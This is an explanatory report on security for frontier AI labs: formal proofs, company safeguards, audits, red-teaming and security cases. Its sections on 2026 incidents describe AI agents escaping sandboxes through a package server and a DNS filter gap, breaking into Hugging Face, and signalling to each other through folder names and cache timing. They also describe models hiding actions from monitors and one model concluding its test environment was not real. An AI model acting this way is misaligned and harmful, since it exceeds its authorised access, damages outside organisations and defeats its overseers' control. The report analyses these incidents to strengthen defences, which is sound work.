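Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested ways of finding code that breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. In one method, the model argues informally that the code is correct and looks for places where the argument fails. According to Help Net Security, the model found 8 of 21 known bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers gave it the rules. The model may have seen some of these bugs in training, but that would have helped it in both tests.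 The same difficulty applies to machine-checked proofs, because an AI that has to guess what a program is for will sometimes treat a mistake as the intended behaviour.

Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, a software-testing company run by Will Wilson, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws by testing the verified code. The company has a commercial interest in promoting testing, but its experience matches the history of seL4.

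Reviewers can reduce the risk of a wrong specification in several ways. A specification is usually much shorter than the code, so they can examine it more closely. They can also prove that it has the consequences they want, as the seL4 team did when it showed that its kernel could keep secrets separate. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model alongside the real program and looking for differences. None of this guarantees that the specification is right, but even a wrong specification is better than a wrong unwritten assumption, because people can read and test it.

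### Hardware and constant change

seL4 crashed in July 2026 because a processor behaved differently from the model in the proof. Engineers can respond by verifying more of the hardware, as chipmakers already do for parts of their processors. But a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that the factory built the chip as designed, or that heat, wear or a deliberate voltage spike won't change how it behaves. Those claims need physical tests, and side channels need measurement. The proof lists every assumption about the hardware, so testers know what to look for.

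Code that changes weekly is a more serious problem for AI companies. The usual solution is to keep the verified part, such as the gateway, separate from everything that changes. For code that has to change, the build system can automatically rerun the proofs and block any release that fails. Shull's department, which requires many of its programmes to deliver working software at least once a year, is trying to fit formal methods into automated builds of this kind.

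AI makes it much more plausible to keep proofs up to date as code changes. The new proofs that Claude wrote after fixing bugs are an early example, but they don't show that a team could maintain proofs through years of redesign. When a failed proof blocks a release, developers are under pressure to weaken the specification until the proof passes, so the company should require separate approval for any change to the specification.

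### Specifications that nobody has understood

If AI can write proofs, developers will be tempted to let it write the specifications too. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped create the seL4 proofs and now run the company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that this can give developers a false sense of security.

Suppose an AI specified the gateway by requiring that "the total size of all packets in the log stays under the cap". A proof of this could be valid even if the gateway sent some packets without logging them. The AI might make this mistake by accident, but a model working against its operators could also write the same specification deliberately.

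A proof that nobody can read is less of a problem, because a checker can be small enough to trust. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher produced with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it. Programmers have written versions of the checker's core in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

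Mathematicians could accept that result because they already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states. There is no such prior agreement about a new specification for an accelerator driver. An untrusted model can safely write the proof, provided the checker rejects any extra assumptions the model adds, but people have to understand the statement being proved.

Reviewers can test their understanding of the specification by deliberately breaking the code, for example by making the gateway send one packet without deducting any credit. If the proof still passes, the specification has missed something. They can also ask a second team to write a specification independently and compare the two. Both methods work well for a one-line rule like the gateway's. For a driver whose specification runs to hundreds of pages, a company would probably do better to redesign the system so that its security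 doesn't depend on the driver.

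## What companies and governments have put into operation, and what the 2026 breaches showed

The leading AI companies protect their models with security closer to good commercial practice than to the draft SL5 network or RAND's secure inference data centre. They added stricter measures during 2026, some hurriedly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from the companies' announcements, which mix controls already in operation with prototypes and plans.

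### Anthropic

Anthropic activated the protections for level 3 of its own AI Safety Level scale (ASL-3) in May 2025. They combined limits on misuse with tighter security for the weights. The security measures included more than 100 controls, among them the early caps on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at non-state attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. That scope roughly matches RAND's SL3, and Anthropic itself judged that it had met the standard.

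Those measures are still the baseline. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap that accompanies its 2026 scaling policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as today's. It hopes they will keep the weights "highly protected against most attackers", but warns that it can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The promise therefore covers the company's effort, and an evaluator would have trouble saying what would break it.

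The roadmap's main security goal is to complete, by 1 July 2027, a "strong majority" of a list of improvements against theft of the weights and tampering with training. Anthropic has removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't tell what a strong majority would leave out. The deadline is also awkward because Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but this one is due months later.

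Anthropic's view of isolated networks shifted during 2026. In May it postponed work on a mock secure research environment, and reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype and was running workloads in it to measure how much productivity researchers would lose, though it hadn't focused on corresponding physical security. It also planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. Starting with inference makes sense because, as RAND explains, a system that only runs finished models is much easier to isolate.

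Anthropic now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic, and a prototype checks that the answers from its production systems come from a particular set of weights. This protects integrity, because answers from a swapped or altered model would fail the check. So far the signing has caught one harmless glitch, which is mildly encouraging, but all the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

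Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the most concrete list of finished measures. In April the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. Fewer people and programs now have standing access to systems that contain model weights, internal services must verify each other's identity, and the computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.

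Blocking by default is the right approach, and an evaluator could check it. How much protection it gives depends on the exceptions, which the post doesn't list.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's strictest measures date from August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI began introducing isolated test environments, restrictions on network access and tools, and stronger encryption and protection for the weights. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

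Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. A significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments. According to the post, detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors.

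OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and that the company had restarted its large training run on 28 August. The post considers two dangers: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. A thief who stole Astra's weights could escape most of the safeguards the post describes, because they run on OpenAI's computers. The August measures include protection for the weights, but none of these posts states which attackers that protection should stop.

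The evidence for the second danger is mostly about how models behave. OpenAI set traps in simulated versions of the hardest tasks in a hacking test, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is reassuring about Astra, but it doesn't show whether the defences would have held if Astra had tried to break them.

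In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's approach as defence in depth, combining aligned models, sandboxes (isolated environments where programs can run without affecting anything outside), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ties its security recommendations to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, about SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and about SL4 for those that could automate it.

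SL2, the lowest of these levels, is designed to stop individual professional hackers, which seems far too little protection for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. Google's real defences are probably much better, because the company has spent years protecting its other services against state hackers. But the framework only recommends levels for given capabilities, so it isn't evidence that Google has reached them. Even SL4 doesn't cover the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

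### Models on government networks

Governments already run commercial models on networks with no connection to the internet. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. In January 2025, OpenAI and the US national laboratories announced that one of the company's reasoning models would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that was due to move to a classified network. Scientists from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced models for agencies that handle classified information, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Department of War's classified network.

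An agreement of this kind shows little more than that a government department wants the model. The Los Alamos arrangement is better evidence that isolated inference is practical, since it involves a named machine and a known group of users. It resembles RAND's secure inference data centre in some ways. The model arrives already trained, and a few cleared people use it on a site that has kept nuclear secrets for decades. But Venado is a general-purpose scientific supercomputer, so it has far more software than RAND would allow.

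Accreditation adds a step that AI companies' own measures mostly lack. Before a US agency can put a system into service, assessors check its security controls, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and sign an authorisation to operate. The official doesn't work for the company that built the model and can refuse. Significant changes normally require a new review, which partly meets the last of the five requirements for high assurance.

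The authorisation is still a decision to accept a risk, not a finding that the risk is small. The assessors work largely from SP 800-53, the catalogue that the draft SL5 standard is built on, and the process doesn't require a proof or even a small enforcing mechanism. Outsiders rarely see the results. The authorisation also concerns the agency's mission and data, whereas the AI company cares at least as much about the weights.

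Accreditation does very little to protect those weights if ordinary customers also use the same model. A spy can ignore the guarded copy in New Mexico and attack the copies in commercial data centres. A classified installation protects the weights only if no other copy exists or every other copy has comparable protection.

Standards for such buildings are at an early stage. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the defence department, the intelligence agencies and NIST to develop technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's draft SP 800-239 begins to cover the computing equipment. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and in January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The code gives developers useful general advice, but it doesn't specify how to build a site that could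 keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### The package server and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

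Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, and many had no internet access. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial package server that it ran internally. The server could reach the internet to download packages. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that this arrangement was meant to reduce direct contact with the outside world.

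The agents found ways to make the package server send other requests for them. They also used it to leave messages for one another, at first in files and later in folder names. The sandbox's own network controls were more effective. On 9 July, they stopped an agent that had broken out of its container from reaching the internet directly, but the agent then went through the package server.

Anderson found much the same fault in GCOS III, where requests made through the operating system bypassed the hardware's checks. At OpenAI, the package server was in effect part of the boundary, and it was far too complicated to analyse completely.

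OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. The dates in the table come from its technical report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | A team noticed some of this activity at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the server | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary |
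| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, and contacted the company as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up a new alert, stopped the tests and made the connection |

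Eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. That delay is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its layers of protection as a way to get emerging threats "identified and blocked quickly".

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. These figures come from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

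The agents were looking for test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. An agent with a task it cannot solve and a very large allowance of computing time has plenty of opportunity to look for another way to get the answer, so these agents did not need instructions to attack anything.

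OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the calculation after learning what to look for. The responders in June got an alert but let the test continue, so the new rule that staff should pause anything they can't explain within 30 minutes is probably a bigger improvement than the extra detectors.

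By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It locked away the weights and removed the package server from the research environment. It then began moving risky code into virtual machines with separate layers of network control around the sandbox and the cluster, so that a single flaw shouldn't open a route to the internet.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

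Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation was running the tests, and someone had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet, so the models reached those systems without escaping from anything.

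Everyone involved had relied on the environment being set up correctly. The models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a follow-up letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, its Mythos 5 model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then concluded that the environment wasn't real.

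The first of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since the company usually reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact and began its full search because of a competitor's announcement.

Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the incidents. This is true of its own buildings and networks, and there is no suggestion that anyone stole the weights. But the company had given outside testers access to models with reduced cyber safeguards, so containing those models also depended on the testers' networks. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", in its spring security drive.

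In a further case, disclosed on 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. With no network boundary in place, the only limit on the model was its understanding of what it was supposed to do.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It built a detector that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach something forbidden, though models had exploited various configuration mistakes.

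Outside testers now have to follow stricter rules. By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the testers verify this before every evaluation. They also first have the model try to find a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision and with no internet connection. They check that the task can be solved, and they phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

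Verifying the connection before each test is the most valuable of these changes, because it would probably have prevented the July incidents with almost no effort. The other changes depend more on the model's cooperation or on a detector that might miss something. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### The gap in the DNS filter

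By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from its most advanced models during training. It had built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web where models can practise browsing and using applications. On 20 September, a research model found a way out of the offline world.

The weak point was the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the network address for a name. Isolated networks often keep some form of DNS because so much software needs it. DNS is a well-known route for leaks because the sender chooses the name in each lookup and can put a message in it. OpenAI filtered these lookups, but a configuration mistake left a gap in the filter. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model used the gap to reach an outside chatbot. According to the headline of TechSpot's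 *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed.

The escape was minor compared with July's, but it happened after two months of hardening, at a company that was looking for this problem. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and used teams of agents to attack its own environments.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and discovered new paths to the internet. OpenAI had kept a few connected services for measurements, logs and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited internet access. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers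 had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version.

The agents also found a way to communicate between isolated tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that one agent changed the data in a processor's cache and another timed how long the data took to load. This is a covert channel of the kind that the Orange Book told evaluators to search for in the 1980s, but it uses a cache instead of a disk. OpenAI responded partly by adding monitoring checks for models that try to collaborate. These checks may catch such messages, but they leave the channel open.

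OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's overall conclusion that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a harder route that a patient attacker could exploit, or an escape that the monitors detect too late to stop.

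METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

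In ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it has reserved substantial computing power for continuous attacks of this kind on its environments. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

### Ordinary sandboxes

All of these were ordinary test environments that ran general-purpose software on shared infrastructure. Engineers set them up to be convenient and realistic enough for research. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but testing provides much weaker evidence of security than what comes with a separation kernel or a data diode. Nobody had listed everything that could leave, and the package server was far too complex to count as a small mechanism. The configurations also changed often, and OpenAI warns in its technical report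 that gaps often appear when several harmless-looking changes combine over days or weeks.

The breaches are therefore little evidence of whether a well-built air gap or one-way link would hold, because the agents faced neither. People who cite them as proof that isolation can't work are mistaken. The breaches do undermine the claim that a company can safely give a capable model a mostly closed network and rely on staff to notice any trouble.

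The 2026 breaches also mean that designers should expect a model to search for a way out. Before then, they could reasonably treat this as a theoretical concern and plan mainly for human thieves. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws within weeks, shared their discoveries and kept trying for as long as the test ran. Agents were using the package server to reach the internet again about two days after it was rebuilt and returned to service, whereas a single obscure flaw in a supporting service might once have gone unexploited for years.

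Full isolation would cost much more than the offline world does. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. Researchers might avoid some of the travel with encrypted links from secure offices, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. OpenAI expects some evaluations to need the live internet. It plans to restore broader access in training once its safeguards have improved enough, but it hasn't said how much improvement that would require.

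OpenAI has at least stated a rule that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". An evaluator would want to delete "arbitrary", because the model that escaped in September had only limited access, so on a strict reading its escape may not have broken the rule.

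## Red teams, audits and security cases as evidence

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before agents escaped from it in 2026, so passing a test is not enough to show that a system is secure. To judge whether an AI facility could keep out a top state attacker, evaluators also have to ask whether a test result would hold against someone more capable than the testers. There are no useful statistics on OC5 operations, so they have to rely on four main kinds of indirect evidence.

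| Evidence | What happens | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | An auditor compares the site and its records with written requirements | The required controls exist and staff use them | The requirements may be too weak |
| Red-team attack | Skilled people try to break in, with the owner's permission | A way in exists, if they find one | Failure says little about better attackers |
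| Continuous testing | Software keeps checking particular controls | Those controls still work today | It finds only faults that someone anticipated |
| Security case | Engineers argue from all the evidence to a stated claim | Which parts of the claim have good support | The argument may be wrong or one-sided |

### Twenty failed attacks

Suppose red teams make 20 attempts to steal a model's weights, and all 20 fail. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual way to put an upper limit on *p* is to find the value that would make this result only 5% likely:

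(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The company can say with 95% confidence that this kind of attack succeeds at most 14% of the time. If three states each made one attempt with a 14% chance of success, there would be a 36% chance that at least one of them got the weights. To bring the limit down to 1%, the company would need 299 failed attacks in a row. The attempts also have to be independent, and a second team that uses the first team's tools will mostly repeat the first team's test.

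A bigger problem is that the 14% applies only to attackers like the testers. Suppose the site's encryptors have a flaw that one intelligence service knows about and no commercial tester does. Every attack by that service on the encryptors would work, but the company would see all 20 test attacks fail whether or not the flaw existed. Running 2,000 such tests would tell it no more about the flaw.

AI agents can make attempts much cheaper, and OpenAI already uses them to attack its own training environments. If an agent failed in all 10,000 attempts, the same formula would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of success per attempt. But that limit would apply only to the same model with the same tools, and a newer model might succeed on its first attempt.

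A successful attack, by contrast, proves that a way in exists, so a company learns most from the strongest attackers it can find.

### Attackers that nobody can hire

In their July 2026 agenda for the field, Gekker and colleagues report that companies can generally hire red teams to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers. Companies also weaken the tests they buy by giving testers too few resources, forbidding realistic tactics or failing to make anyone fix the problems they find.

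Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI companies and governments. They disclose that the agenda's proposals on red-teaming and audits could expand Irregular's market, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the agenda. RAND gave this disclosure to independent reviewers with no financial stake and asked them to look for bias. The finding about OC5 is fairly easy to believe despite the conflict, because it identifies a limit of the kind of service Irregular sells.

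The rankings need more caution. The researchers invited 30 experts to initial interviews and spoke to five, which helped them draw up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop, half of them from industry, added ideas and scored each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved. The researchers then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

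Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming are second in the published list for cost-effectiveness but third on the raw scores, because Gekker and colleagues left out audit protocols, which scored higher (1.74 against 1.27) but were already in the importance list.

Small changes in the scoring would have changed these positions. The researchers converted the importance scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If one participant had given audit protocols a 5 instead of a 4, they would have risen from seventh place to at least fourth. The rankings show that a group of well-informed people thought both projects were worth doing, but they aren't a reliable guide to which matters more.

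### Starting the test inside

Companies can get around part of the OC5 problem by splitting an attack in two:

chance of theft = chance of getting in × chance of reaching and removing the weights once inside

A state's chance of getting in depends on secret methods, so no tester can measure it. The company can instead assume the state will get in and test the remaining defenses. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving testers an employee's credentials, physical access to the building, full knowledge of the design, and the kind of network access an attacker could gain from a zero-day, a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about.

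A company could give red-team testers full control of a server inside a weight enclave and challenge them to get the weights out. If they fail, the result doesn't depend on their skill at breaking into the enclave, but it does depend on their skill at the rest of the attack, since a state might know of a flaw in the device that limits outgoing data that the testers don't. The company could therefore test each layer separately, assuming each time that the others have failed. This is much better than an ordinary red-team test, though it can't show how well a layer would resist a method that only a state knows.

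Gekker and colleagues also want the specifications to set how many person-years of expertise a test needs and to allow testers to use malware, deceive staff and try to enter the building. They suggest example deadlines of two weeks for fixing urgent flaws and four weeks for other high-priority ones, followed by another test. Retesting is important because a company's claim that it has fixed a flaw is weak evidence.

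A government red team is probably the closest substitute for a state attacker that a company could bring in. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security rules, reports that some US government teams use classified intelligence to imitate countries such as China and Russia. Government tests also take longer. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

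Government teams are scarce, however. One team would need more than 13 years to run 20 eight-month tests, and the system would have changed completely by then. Mitch and colleagues note that military red teams have long struggled to keep enough staff and that CISA's team shrank in early 2025. AI companies may also be reluctant to let the government into their networks.

Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. Defenders can learn a lot because they see each technique as the attackers use it. But they know an attack is coming, so the exercise is poor evidence of whether they would notice a real one.

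### Checking every hour

A red-team result describes the system on the days of the test. If a configuration fault appears at a random time and the company checks only once a year, the fault will go unnoticed for six months on average. If the fault allows a forbidden connection, a program that tries to open that connection every hour would find it in about half an hour on average. Such a check would have suited the outside test environment that someone mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first unauthorised access there.

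Gekker and colleagues recommend continuous checks alongside periodic outside audits. The checks work best for exact rules, such as "this server can't reach the internet", and are much less useful against an attacker who finds a route nobody thought to check. The checking program should run outside the system it checks, so that an intruder can't easily fake the results.

### What makes inspection effective

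Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules for several industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They conclude that effective regimes need a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it.

Their strongest evidence is about organisations that assess themselves. HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' health information, at first relied mainly on health-care organisations to assess themselves. When the regulator began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some didn't even use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The department now requires many contractors to have an outside assessment. If organisations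 were wrong about something so simple, their own word is a poor basis for believing that they have secured a weight enclave against a foreign intelligence service.

Outside checks can also be inadequate. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but at one point the regulator had only 60 investigators.

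The chemical rules set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft, and let each site propose its own plan for meeting them, which inspectors then reviewed. This flexibility would suit AI companies, whose sites and methods vary, but it requires inspectors who can recognise a bad plan. The regulator hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some sites no longer found it relevant. The law behind the rules expired in 2023, so the government can't enforce them.

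Nuclear regulation is the most promising model for AI. A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke. Operators must report incidents and performance measures, and the commission concentrates its inspections on operators with serious or repeated problems. Gekker and colleagues point out that it also stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site.

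A resident inspector can see how people work day to day, including the shortcuts they would avoid during a scheduled visit. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the number of inspectors would be manageable, with about 40 needed for 20 sites. Finding 40 people who understand both AI systems and state attackers would be much harder. Inspectors would also need to rotate between sites, since they may become reluctant to criticise staff they have shared an office with for years.

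Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regime produces the best security. Their cases are good evidence that outside inspectors find failures that organisations miss or don't report, but much weaker evidence that inspection stops capable attackers.

### Laboratories, self-accreditation and the law

The draft SL5 standard lets a company accredit its own buildings, whereas a manufacturer can't award itself a Common Criteria certificate. Experience with HIPAA and defence contractors suggests that allowing self-accreditation is a mistake.

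AI companies couldn't simply have their security audited by accredited Common Criteria laboratories, because these examine single products rather than whole sites that keep changing. Gekker and colleagues report that there are no agreed procedures for auditing AI security. They want auditors to test how controls work in practice as well as read documents, and suggest keeping auditing separate from consulting, rotating assessors and allowing government spot checks. They also call for research on whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies with high scores have fewer incidents. Without that research, people might trust a certificate for an AI site much more than they should.

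An Illinois act signed on 6 July 2026 requires annual independent audits, which similar laws in California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement covers companies that develop the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

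Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires each developer it covers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must cover, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. From 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor with no financial conflicts must assess the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report.

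Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a move from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. That is an improvement, but the law mainly tests whether a company keeps its own commitments. If a company committed in its framework to a quarterly review of who can access the weights, an auditor could confirm that the reviews took place without anyone attempting an attack. The company could pass the audit and still be an easy target for a state. The auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models, which is different from expertise in how intelligence services break into buildings.

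Other legal requirements mostly produce documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how the company's practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A document like this gives outsiders specific claims to check, but publishing it doesn't test them.

### Putting the evidence together

A security case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is secure enough for a stated use against stated threats. It adapts the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper counts training as part of development, so a company could be expected to make its case before a training run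 begins.

Suppose a company claims that nobody can steal a certain trillion-parameter model over the network within five years. It could break the claim into four parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave holds the only copy of the weights | Audit of storage, backups and courier records | Someone may have made a copy before the audit |
| Data can leave only through one gateway | Inspection of the cables, and red-team tests that start inside the enclave | A state may know a route that the testers don't |
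| The gateway passes at most 7,300 bits per second | Formal proof, plus continuous measurement | The installed device may differ from the proved design |
| A usable copy needs at least 1.15 trillion bits | Experiments on compressing weights | The experiments used much smaller models |

At that rate, 1.15 trillion bits take five years to leave. The argument holds only if all four parts are true. If the company is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 81% sure of all four. The table also shows where more work would help most. Another month of testing the gateway would add little if nobody knows how many copies of the weights exist.

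This is the best way to use the other kinds of evidence, because it makes the company say what each test is supposed to prove. A red team's failure to find a second route out is evidence for only one row of the table. A reviewer can also see when a change undermines the argument. If the company opens a second enclave with another copy of the weights, the first row is false and the five-year claim no longer follows, even if every device still works perfectly.

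A well-organised argument can still be wrong. An official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed all 14 people on board, strongly criticised the aircraft's safety case. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and they missed serious dangers. AI companies risk a similar mistake, because the people writing a security case will usually know which answer their employer wants. The company should therefore ask outside reviewers to find the weakest row in the table, and agree in advance what it will stop doing if they succeed.
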